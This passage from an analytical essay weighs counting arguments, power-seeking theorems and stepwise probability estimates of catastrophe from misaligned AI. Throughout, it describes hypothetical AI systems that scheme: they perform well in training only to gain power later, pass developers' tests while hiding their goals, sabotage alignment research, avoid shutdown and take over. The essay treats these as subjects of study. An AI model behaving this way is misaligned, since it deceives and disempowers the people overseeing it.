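These arguments all treat the degree of alignment as fixed, but AI systems will probably help to build and align their successors. Davidson imagines millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed. Each generation could align the next one better if it is aligned well enough to make progress, but badly misaligned systems may sabotage the work. He therefore suspects that intermediate alignment is unstable, though he allows that it might persist if AI systems neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds.

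Barak reaches a similar view from a different argument. He thinks present models show "bounded misalignment", in which they may misread an instruction or cheat at a task but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If that remains true, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another. He treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously as AI improves itself. He thinks the rate of change is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment to grow or shrink, and he is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

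That reasoning doesn't rule out a stable middle. Suppose *m* measures misalignment, new capabilities add to it at a constant rate *a*, and developers remove a fixed proportion *b* of it per year. Then d*m*/d*t* = *a* − *bm*, and misalignment settles at *a*/*b* whatever its starting level. If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1, that level is 0.2. Misalignment above it shrinks and misalignment below it grows, so reaching it doesn't require a coincidence. Whether real AI development would behave like this depends on whether correction keeps working as systems become more capable, which Davidson's argument also puts in doubt. Even an unstable middle could have permanent effects if a lock-in happened before alignment improved or collapsed.

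## Counting possible AI goals and possible futures

A misaligned AI could kill everyone, keep some people alive, or give people nearly everything they want. Since there are no past cases to learn from, one way to estimate the probabilities of these outcomes is to count possibilities. Far more possible goals would lead an AI to push people aside than to help them, so an AI with unknown goals might seem likely to push them aside. All such counting arguments require a reason to give each possibility the same weight.

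### Equal weights for unequal divisions

The usual reason is the principle of indifference, under which people assign equal probabilities to outcomes when they know nothing that favours one over another. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities, as with the choice between spreading probability evenly over resources or over value. The next table applies the principle to human extinction, assuming a population of eight billion.

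| Cases that get equal probability | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinct, not extinct | 1 in 2 |
| The five worlds of Aaronson and Barak | 1 in 5 |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to eight billion | About 1 in 8 billion |
| Every combination of who lives and who dies | 1 in 2^8,000,000,000 |

All four rows are based on the same ignorance. The last row implies that the number of survivors will almost certainly be within 200,000 of four billion, which nobody has any reason to believe. The two-way division in the first row leads to a contradiction, although it may look more natural than the others. If one asked separately about extinction, a permanent human dictatorship and a near-best future, each would get a probability of 1/2, even though at most one of them can happen.

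*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circumference, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circumference, is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. If its two endpoints are random, the probability is 1/3. If it passes through a random point on a radius, at right angles to that radius, the probability is 1/2. If its midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

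The post argues that claims about "most possible goals" have the same gap. A list of goals simplifies very complicated minds, and simplifying can distort proportions, much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often, which weakens the apparent support that dice and coins give to the principle of indifference. Someone who applied the principle to the angle at which a die comes to rest, treating all angles in three dimensions as equally likely, would expect dice to balance on their corners, which they almost never do. The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. When one quantity explains another, he would spread probability evenly only over the explanatory one. Belrose and Pope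 don't accept this repair, but it suggests that anyone counting AI goals should ask whether an AI's goals explain its behaviour or only summarise it.

### The counting argument for scheming

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that it gets more reward on a set of tasks. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, makes many small adjustments. A scheming AI would do well in training only because doing so would help it gain power later.

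*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents a counting argument for expecting AIs to scheme. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting gold coins, getting reward, or something that nearly always accompanies these. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, including paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins while developers are watching. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

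Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, because training might favour one class of AI over the other however many members each has. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate dinner. Suppose Bob's only choices are Chinese and Mexican restaurants, and his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Weighting each restaurant equally gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while weighting each cuisine equally gives 50%. If Bob loves Mexican food, the chance may be much lower. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't especially principled. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming developers use fairly standard methods to train goal-directed systems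 capable of scheming.

Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1% or less. They reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything general. A network that overfits gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Its outputs on new examples can be anything, so many more functions overfit than generalise.

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trains on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of those assignments get all 992 right. A function drawn at random from this group would answer about 0.005% of the other problems correctly. Real networks do far better, and wider networks tend to generalise better than narrow ones even though they can represent more bad functions.

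Tom Goldstein and colleagues created networks that overfit badly by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on test data, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ordinary training started in the same region of possible networks and reached 98.5%. Training evidently isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data.

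### What to count

The example shows that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but counting something else could still give the right one. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones. Suppose a network's parameters hold 1,000 bits of information. If memorising the training answers uses 600 bits, the other 400 can have any values, so 2^400 settings memorise. If a general rule for addition uses 100 bits, 2^900 settings implement the rule. There may be many more functions that memorise than functions that add correctly, but about 3 × 10^150 times as many settings add correctly as memorise. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

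This repair changes what the argument depends on. One commenter asked what the counting still contributes once simplicity determines the weights. Another answered that every reasonable set of weights he could define still gave misaligned goals most of the weight. The first commenter objected that a similar argument ought to rule out image classifiers and chatbots, which people have trained successfully. He also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of training games fixed this, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new examples.

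The success of ordinary machine learning is weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting. A network that memorises its training data has to store the answers it gives, but a schemer can work out the right answer whatever its goal is, so training data may do little to distinguish between schemers with different goals. Developers can also detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, but a competent schemer would pass those tests.

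Scheming takes extra computation, since the AI has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and look out for chances to take power. Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the benefit of a simpler goal. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so a goal that is simpler by one such concept saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He also supposes that the model performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and that a schemer spends at least ten of them, or 0.1%, deciding to behave well. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more. He calls this a toy calculation, and parameters and steps are not in the same units. Ten steps would also matter much less to a model that can remember its decision or reason at length before answering.

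Belrose and Pope doubt that AI systems will store a goal in a separate part that developers or training could change without changing anything else. They think a network learns many habits for different situations, and that a "goal" is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. If so, spreading probability evenly over goals makes little sense. But people also learn habits, and some people still pursue hidden aims for years. The lack of a separate goal component would therefore make the strict count less credible, but it wouldn't make scheming impossible.

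How likely training is to produce each goal can easily matter more than how many goals are possible. Suppose there are 999 misaligned goals and one intended goal. If all are equally likely, the chance of the intended goal is 0.1%. If training makes the intended goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, its chance rises to 50%, and if 100,000 times as likely, to 99%. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* made the same point with deliberately invented figures. He gave a random network that happened to be superintelligent a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly, but raised this to about 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. Almost all of the disagreement is then about how training changes the probability of each goal.

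The same commenter argued that friendly goals will be rare in nearly any space of possibilities unless somebody builds very specific information into the AI. The post's author replied that only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet it isn't very hard for a selection process to produce legs repeatedly. We don't yet know whether any practical training process does the same for friendliness, and we can't find out by counting possible goals.

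### Theorems about most reward functions

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an AI a reason to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

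A small example shows what "most" means in their results. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. It cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards for shutdown, A and B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four, or two thirds. If the agent could choose among 99 states by staying on, that share would be 99%. Any other set of distinct rewards would give the same shares.

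Turner and colleagues generalise this idea to a choice between two actions that lead to separate regions, where the futures available in one region include a copy of those available in the other after some relabelling of the states. Any beliefs about the agent's reward function can be varied by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the resulting cases favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other action.

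They also define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there. In symbols,

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*) is the best total reward attainable from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, E is the average over reward functions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

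These results don't give the probability that a real AI will avoid shutdown. A real agent has one reward function, and if shutdown has the highest reward, the agent will shut down. Turner and colleagues note that the power of a state depends on the distribution of reward functions, and that some distributions give the most power to shutdown. Their theorems also assume perfectly optimal agents, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of other decision procedures whose targets change with a parameter. Applying the extended results to a real AI still requires knowing which parameters training will produce.

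Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that there is also a large gap between having a use for power and taking over the world. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise value staying switched on without being willing to disempower humanity for it. Even if we could count the misaligned goals, we would learn little about how bad the outcome would be. By some definitions, an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but a world it ran could still be close to the best feasible one.

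Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows that the theorems also depend on how one divides the cases. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small example above, dividing shutdown into 99 such states and leaving A and B unchanged would make Dreamland optimal for 99 of every 101 orders of reward that matter, or 98%.

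If that result describes real agents, developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the harmless states are much the same and value them similarly, it is wrong to swap rewards among states as though each were equally likely to have any reward. But that also weakens the original count, which treated shutdown as one state among many. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second answer. The theorems still show how the structure of a situation can reward keeping options open. Forecasting with them requires evidence that small changes in training would produce something like the swapped reward functions.

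In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow instead puts a probability distribution over an agent's desires, and he reaches weaker conclusions. According to Thorstad's description of Gallow's results, agents may tend to favour choices that leave options open, but disempowering humans might not be one of those choices, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also prefer to keep an option without doing everything possible to protect it. Gallow's approach makes the assumed probabilities explicit, but it doesn't show that training will produce desires with those probabilities.

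### Measuring the weights

If the answer depends on the weights, it would help to measure them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate a trained network's local volume, which is how much of the space of possible parameter settings behaves like that network. When they measure this volume using the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters, it equals the probability that a network's random starting parameters fall in that region before any training.

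To estimate the region's size, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained network and move its parameters in a random direction until its predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions and calculate the size from the distances. If the directions are chosen purely at random, the estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. In a space with 31 million dimensions, a direction with a 1% longer distance contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss the directions with the longest distances. They therefore sample more often from directions in which changes seem to have little effect, and correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

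For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the paper estimates a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000, roughly the chance of correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The paper also compares an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one that performs well on its training data but generalises badly. The poisoned network has a larger local volume than the ordinary one for much of the training, but a smaller one at the end.

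This fits what Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis, the idea that training favours networks that generalise because they occupy more of the space. They think the strongest form, in which training samples low-error networks exactly in proportion to volume and starting probabilities, is likely false for real networks. Confirming any particular version would require more research, and they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

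The main comparison needed to forecast AI goals, between the total volume of all schemers and that of all aligned systems, is still missing. Scherlis and Belrose measure a region around one network at a time, but each of these groups could consist of many separate regions. They compare behaviour on samples of ordinary data, using 20 passages of text for Pythia, so two networks that differed only when they had a chance to seize power could look identical. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested this. They also suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given final behaviour. That would be close to the probability a forecaster wants, if somebody could identify the behaviour.

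### Rare arrangements that people aim for

The Pythia figure also shows that we can infer little about an outcome's likelihood from its rarity alone. Someone picking parameters at random would never find that model, but its developers produced it by ordinary training. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi make the same point using General Motors and its cars, an example similar to the earlier one about engineers and aeroplanes.

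One view is that the most valuable future uses of resources are more likely than a uniform count of possible arrangements implies, because some people will try to do as much good as possible. The most harmful uses would also be more likely than the count implies, but by much less, because a few people may try to do as much harm as possible.

The comparison with cars may make the task look too easy. General Motors can test a car and try again if it doesn't work, while developers might not get a second attempt with an AI that has taken control. People also agree on what a working car is, but not everybody agrees on what a successful future would be. The comparison removes a bad argument for pessimism, but a forecaster still has to estimate how many people will aim for a good future and how well they can steer towards it.

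### Credence and shares of quantum branches

Quantum physics may seem to offer a way to count futures that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cases. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight. One could then ask in what share of branches, by weight, humanity aligns superintelligence. A forecaster with a 20% credence in success might assume the answer is 20%.

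That doesn't follow, because a credence also reflects uncertainty about facts that are the same in every branch. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi should have a 10% credence that it is 7, but it is 7 either in all branches or in none. The difficulty of alignment may be similar. Suppose a forecaster has a 20% credence that alignment is easy enough for nearly every branch to succeed, and an 80% credence that it is so hard that almost none does. The forecaster's credence in success is about 20%, but the share of branches that succeed is close to either 0% or 100%.

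Most real forecasts probably mix both kinds of doubt. Suppose 90% of branches succeed if alignment is easy and 2.5% succeed if it is hard. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that alignment is easy then has a 20% credence in success (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025), even though the true share of successful branches is either 90% or 2.5%. The share also depends on when the branches being counted split. Branches that split last week contain almost the same companies and training methods, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, while branches that split a century ago could have developed AI in very different ways.

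For a bet on whether this branch succeeds, only the 20% matters. The source of the doubt also matters to someone who hopes that humanity will do well in at least some branches. If the doubt is entirely about chance events that differ between branches, humanity is certain to succeed in a fifth of them, but if it is entirely about how hard alignment is, there is an 80% chance that humanity fails in almost all of them.

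## Estimates that researchers build step by step

Another way to estimate the probability of an outcome is to divide the path to it into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. A forecaster can also divide the possible outcomes into cases and assign a probability to each. Few people have published either kind of estimate in enough detail to show what they expect between extinction and the best feasible future. Most of these estimates date from 2021 to 2023, so they may not reflect what those people believe today.

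### Christiano's division of the outcomes

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists the separate probabilities that Christiano gave in April 2023 for several events that people call doom. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, account for 9.

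His highest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures during a period of rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy. That leaves 54% for the outcomes he didn't list.

| Outcome | Probability |
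|---|---|
| AI takeover, most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, most people die | 9% |
| Future irreversibly damaged in another way, most people survive | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Half of the takeovers therefore leave most people alive. The subtraction is slightly inexact because the estimate for deaths has a ten-year limit and the estimate for takeovers doesn't, but Christiano said almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years. By "most" he meant more than half, so a takeover that killed five billion people and left three billion alive belongs in the first row.

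The two rows where the future is damaged but most people survive add up to 26%, more than half of Christiano's 46% probability of doom. Other forecasters divide doom very differently. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his doom figure. For Christiano, that share can't be above 43% (20/46). A commenter who compared the two gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of 17%. In this small group, people who gave doom a higher probability attributed a smaller share of it to extinction by 2050. Part of the difference comes from beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, since AI that arrived in 2045 might not kill anyone before 2050.

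The remaining 54% covers futures that aren't irreversibly damaged, but the table doesn't specify how good they would be. If irreversibly damaged futures are worth 0 and the others average 0.1, as in MacAskill's example figures, the mean of Christiano's distribution is about 0.05. If the others average 0.9, the mean is about 0.49.

A commenter on the diagrams also objected to treating "good" and "irreversibly damaged" as the only two possibilities. For example, a dictator might rule for a thousand years and then change or lose power, and civilisation could then flourish for a billion years.

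Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said only one of them, the 15% chance that human-built AI takes over, was even related to his job. That figure depends partly on how hard he expects people to try to prevent takeover. If nobody tried, he would raise it to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" has a clear meaning, because companies would fix some of the problems just to make a good product.

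### Soares's forecasts over seven bins

Soares split his probability among seven bins according to how good the future would be, from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia. In 2022, Bensinger asked him how likely each bin would be in four scenarios: humans build superintelligence and solve every problem involved in aiming it at what they would ideally want, humans never build superintelligence, a random alien species takes control of the reachable universe, and humans build misaligned superintelligence.

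Soares considered the second scenario unrealistic but estimated its outcomes in two stages. He first gave a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that humans would stay in control. He then estimated how good the future would be in each case. The table converts his odds into percentages.

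| Bin | If humans stay in control | All three cases together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About 0 | About 0 |

If misaligned alien AI always leads to Unconscious Meh, his two columns also imply about a 41% chance of Pretty Good when aliens themselves take over, 28% for Conscious Meh and 22% for Unconscious Meh. He thought evolution would give some aliens values that overlap with human ones, though many of them might not be conscious.

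He was much more pessimistic about misaligned AI built by humans. He expected it, by default, to kill everyone and fill the reachable universe with something worthless, an Unconscious Meh outcome. He was about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligent systems would be conscious. In all four scenarios he gave Strong Dystopia a near-zero probability, because he thought it would require something that actively worked against human values.

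These forecasts cover more of the range than Christiano's, but the Weak Utopia bin is so wide that it includes futures of very different value. Soares guessed that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well. This can be only loosely true of the mean, since a 3% chance of Strong Utopia alone adds almost 0.03. Even with a mean of 0.05, the futures in his Weak Utopia bin could be worth at most about 0.14 on average, assuming that the lower bins add nothing. His 68% chance of Weak Utopia if humans stay in control is therefore compatible with losing most of the future's value.

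The scenarios also barely account for partial alignment. An AI that faithfully served one company would count as misaligned here, but it wouldn't necessarily turn galaxies into anything worthless. A reader who tried the exercise under *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* cut the odds of a good outcome by about half because several groups might each have well-aligned AI and still ruin the future by following short-term incentives. Soares called his numbers off the cuff and said they didn't come from a quantitative model.

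### Multiplying conditional steps

Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) combines the probabilities of six steps into a single probability. It concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, can make plans, and understand their position in the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

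| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
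| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps, and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. He later raised the estimate to about 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, couldn't find a published account of which steps had changed. Doubling either of the 40% figures would produce the increase.

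Nearly all of the outcomes between catastrophe and the best future fall within the 95% probability that Carlsmith leaves for everything other than existential catastrophe. That 95% includes worlds where nobody builds advanced AI by 2070, worlds where a dictator uses obedient AI, and worlds that go wonderfully. Carlsmith's last step covers how bad a permanent loss of power would be, but he gives a 95% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe, which leaves less than 0.3 percentage points of the total probability for a loss that isn't one.

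A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses the same method and arrives at 2.6%. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The reviewer lists five things that could prevent this and gives each a probability on the assumption that the others have failed:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
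- Ordinary training produces AI that isn't catastrophically misaligned (70%).
- Researchers solve alignment with better methods (70%).
- An AI tries something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and people shut the technology down (60%).
- Superintelligence turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. This covers misaligned AI killing or disempowering people. The reviewer gives about 8% more to other ways AI could soon lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The reviewer expects most of the value humanity loses to come from futures that are merely much worse than they could have been.

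The third and fourth probabilities look high for cases in which earlier methods have already failed. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the reviewer expected, so better methods are less likely to work. If those methods also fail, misalignment may be hard to detect, which makes a timely shutdown less likely. Lowering the third probability from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 30% would raise the result to about 9%.

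The reviewer was uneasy about giving a much lower estimate than other people who had studied the subject, and listed several of their figures. Ord estimated about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman 20%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander both about a third. MacAskill gave a range of roughly 1% to 40% for an existential catastrophe from AI takeover.

### Whether long chains understate risk

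Bensinger objected to Carlsmith's conclusion before he objected to any particular step. He thought the world looked headed for an AI catastrophe, and he asked what evidence could ever raise Carlsmith's probability if the existing evidence left it at around 6%. He suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a low product regardless of how likely the claim is.

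An estimate built step by step can come out too low. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, and the effect of this caution compounds when the steps are multiplied. Ten steps at 90% each give a total of 35%, while ten steps at 99% give 90%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as someone accidentally deploying an AI that had looked unattractive to use.

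The most important error is to estimate each step without taking into account that the earlier ones happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe by nature. In the dangerous case, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in the safe case each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the dangerous case becomes 90% likely and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. After two steps, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct probability of all six steps is about 27%, or 17 times the first estimate.

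Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities, so the objection is that people find it hard to imagine the conditions fully, not that his formula was wrong. He replied that if an argument isn't split into steps, people can miss how many things must be true for it to hold. He added a version with fewer premises, and phrased the premises both positively and negatively to check whether the wording affected his answers. He also doubted that scenarios outside his six steps made up more than about half of the risk. On his original figures, the total would then be at most about 10%.

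Another participant defended the method from experience with geopolitical forecasting. People often overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as an altercation between two countries leading to war, and asking about each necessary step tends to correct this. The same participant noted that listing several alternative routes to an outcome can also mislead, because if each seems fairly plausible, people may become too confident that one of them will lead there.

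A survey by Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, provides a little evidence on the size of the effect. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability at each step of a modified version of Carlsmith's model, and for a direct estimate of the final outcome.

| Estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if people build human-level AI | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
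|---|---|---|
| Product of the average answers for each step | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Dividing the problem into steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Bensinger predicted a decrease, but this one is far too small to explain the difference between 5% and 90%. The survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and some of the difference may have come from unclear wording, since respondents understood "alignment" differently.

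Carlsmith expected people who disagreed with his conclusion to disagree mainly about the steps. That seems to be true of MIRI's researchers. Changing Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth probabilities to 95%, 97% and 99% while keeping the other three raises the product from 5% to 45%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether people will build such systems by 2070.

### A chain of conditions for survival

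In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas some readers thought he saw catastrophe as the outcome with narrow requirements. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within the lifetimes of people now living at over 90%.

He listed about fifteen conditions, in three groups. First, a workable plan for using early AI to prevent disaster must exist, a leading organisation must adopt it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. Second, researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, largely without an advanced AI to study. Third, the organisation that builds the AI must care about alignment, tell real solutions from false ones under pressure, recognise warning signs, and keep its technology from leaking.

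Multiplying can also mislead in the opposite direction. If catastrophe requires six independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%, but if survival requires six such events, the probability of catastrophe is 98.4%. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of the events can get a very low or very high probability of catastrophe by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

Soares accepted that his conditions are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is very competent. If it is, it meets each of fifteen conditions with 99% probability; if not, it meets each with 50% probability. The chance of meeting them all is then 8.6%. Each condition has an overall probability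 of 54.9%, so multiplying them as if they were independent would give about 1 in 8,000.

Nearly all of the 8.6% comes from the competent case, so adding more conditions would hardly change it. Soares's forecast therefore depends more on his low opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. His main evidence for that opinion was the response to COVID-19, including the US government's ban on private testing and its seizure of protective equipment that states had bought. This is reasonable evidence that institutions can fail in an emergency, but much weaker evidence for a 90% chance of failure at a different task that other organisations would carry out over a longer time.

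A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list omits an assumption it needs, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. The list also equates misalignment with existential catastrophe, but an AI could do things people don't want without causing one. Another commenter said the list left out the possibility of a large effort to avert disaster after an early warning, and the possibility that AI would develop slowly.

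Bensinger defended the unstated assumption by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. Evolution never selected people for their ability to do science, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally in under a second. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years of study after playing against itself for about 72 hours. He admitted that this strongly suggests but doesn't prove that the same would happen in science, where progress depends on physical data.

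MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that AI could quickly outperform people in any of several ways, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that one would be enough. If five possible advantages are independent and each has a 40% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 92%. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether scientific progress is limited mainly by thinking or by experiments, that chance may be no higher than 40%. An estimate based on a list of alternative routes can therefore be wrong if it ignores correlation, as can one based on a list of requirements.

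### Uncertain inputs

Most of these estimates use one number for each step, although the forecasters admit that many of the numbers could be wrong by a large factor. Bates replaced each number with a range of possible values, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had developed for another problem. The method draws a value for every step from a distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of the final risk.

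Suppose, for example, that catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average probability of each step is 50%, so the mean risk is again 1.6%, but the possible values of the risk vary widely.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 53% |
| 5 | 9% | 5.9% |
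| 4 | 23% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 34% | Below 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.07%, less than a twentieth of the mean. As in Moorhouse and MacAskill's product of five factors, a single low value makes the whole product low. More than half of the mean comes from the top row, which has only a 1 in 64 chance of being correct.

Bates found a similar pattern with the survey answers. The headline estimate was 1.6%, and the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%, even though multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. These figures can be consistent. If the values for different steps are independent and keep their survey averages, the mean risk is still 18.7%. With more than half of the distribution below 3%, the rest must average at least 34% to produce that mean. Bates acknowledged that a pessimist could describe the result as a large chance of low risk combined with a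 smaller chance of very high risk.

For a bet on whether catastrophe will happen, the mean is the right figure. If a coin toss decides whether someone faces a 50% or a 1% risk of death, their chance of dying is 25.5%. The book reviewer who arrived at 2.6% gave a similar example. Someone might start with an estimate of 1%, then decide that there is a 90% chance this figure is right, a 2% chance that the risk is 30% and an 8% chance that there is no risk. Their estimate should rise to 1.5%, even though they think the risk is more likely to be below 1% than above it.

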